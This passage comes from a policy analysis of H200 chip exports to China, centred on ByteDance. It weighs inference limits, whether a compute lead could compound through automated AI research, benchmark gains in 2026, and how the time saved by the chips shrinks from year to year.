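A trailing company with little inference capacity can also limit how long its models run on each question, charge a high price for access or move users to a smaller model. Its users would then experience a longer lag than the benchmarks imply. Beijing wants to reserve inference for Chinese chips, so H200s would ease this problem only indirectly, by taking over training and freeing other chips for inference.

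### Could a lead in compute compound?

AI models increasingly do AI research, and running them takes compute. An American laboratory with 20 to 40 times the compute of 75,000 H200s could run proportionally more automated researchers. If these researchers discover better methods and the laboratory keeps the methods secret, its lead could grow even if the ratio of chips stays the same.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. When the best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a three-month lag equals 3.5 points. Progress seems to have been faster in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a gain at roughly twice the earlier rate. At that pace, a three-month lag would equal about 7 points. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI adjusts old scores when it adds new tests.

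If AI progress became very fast, two months could separate a laboratory that had automated most of its research from one that hadn't. This is the best argument that even small differences in compute matter, but it applies far more strongly to the American companies' millions of chips than to one Chinese company's 75,000. It also holds only while the new methods stay secret, and such methods have usually spread within months.

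### What happens after the chips are installed?

The time saved in the table would shrink each year, because the 75,000 H200s are a one-time addition. If ByteDance's other compute doubled each year, the H200s would add 22% in the first year, 11% in the second and less than 6% in the third. The time saved would fall from 1.7 months in the first year to 0.9 months in the second and about two weeks in the third. If ByteDance started from the lower total after the November rule, the time saved would fall from 3.2 months to 0.9 months by the third year.

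A new allowance every year would slow this decline, but each would have to be larger than the last to keep up. American companies are also replacing their Hopper chips with Blackwell and soon Vera Rubin, so the H200 will be two generations old by 2027.

The early months could still be valuable. A company that trained a better model in 2027 could use it to write training data, help with research and attract customers. It would keep those benefits even after the H200s had become a small part of its compute. The H200s would also arrive before most competing Chinese chips. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, which should be roughly as fast as the H200, in late 2027, and a large supply would probably take longer.
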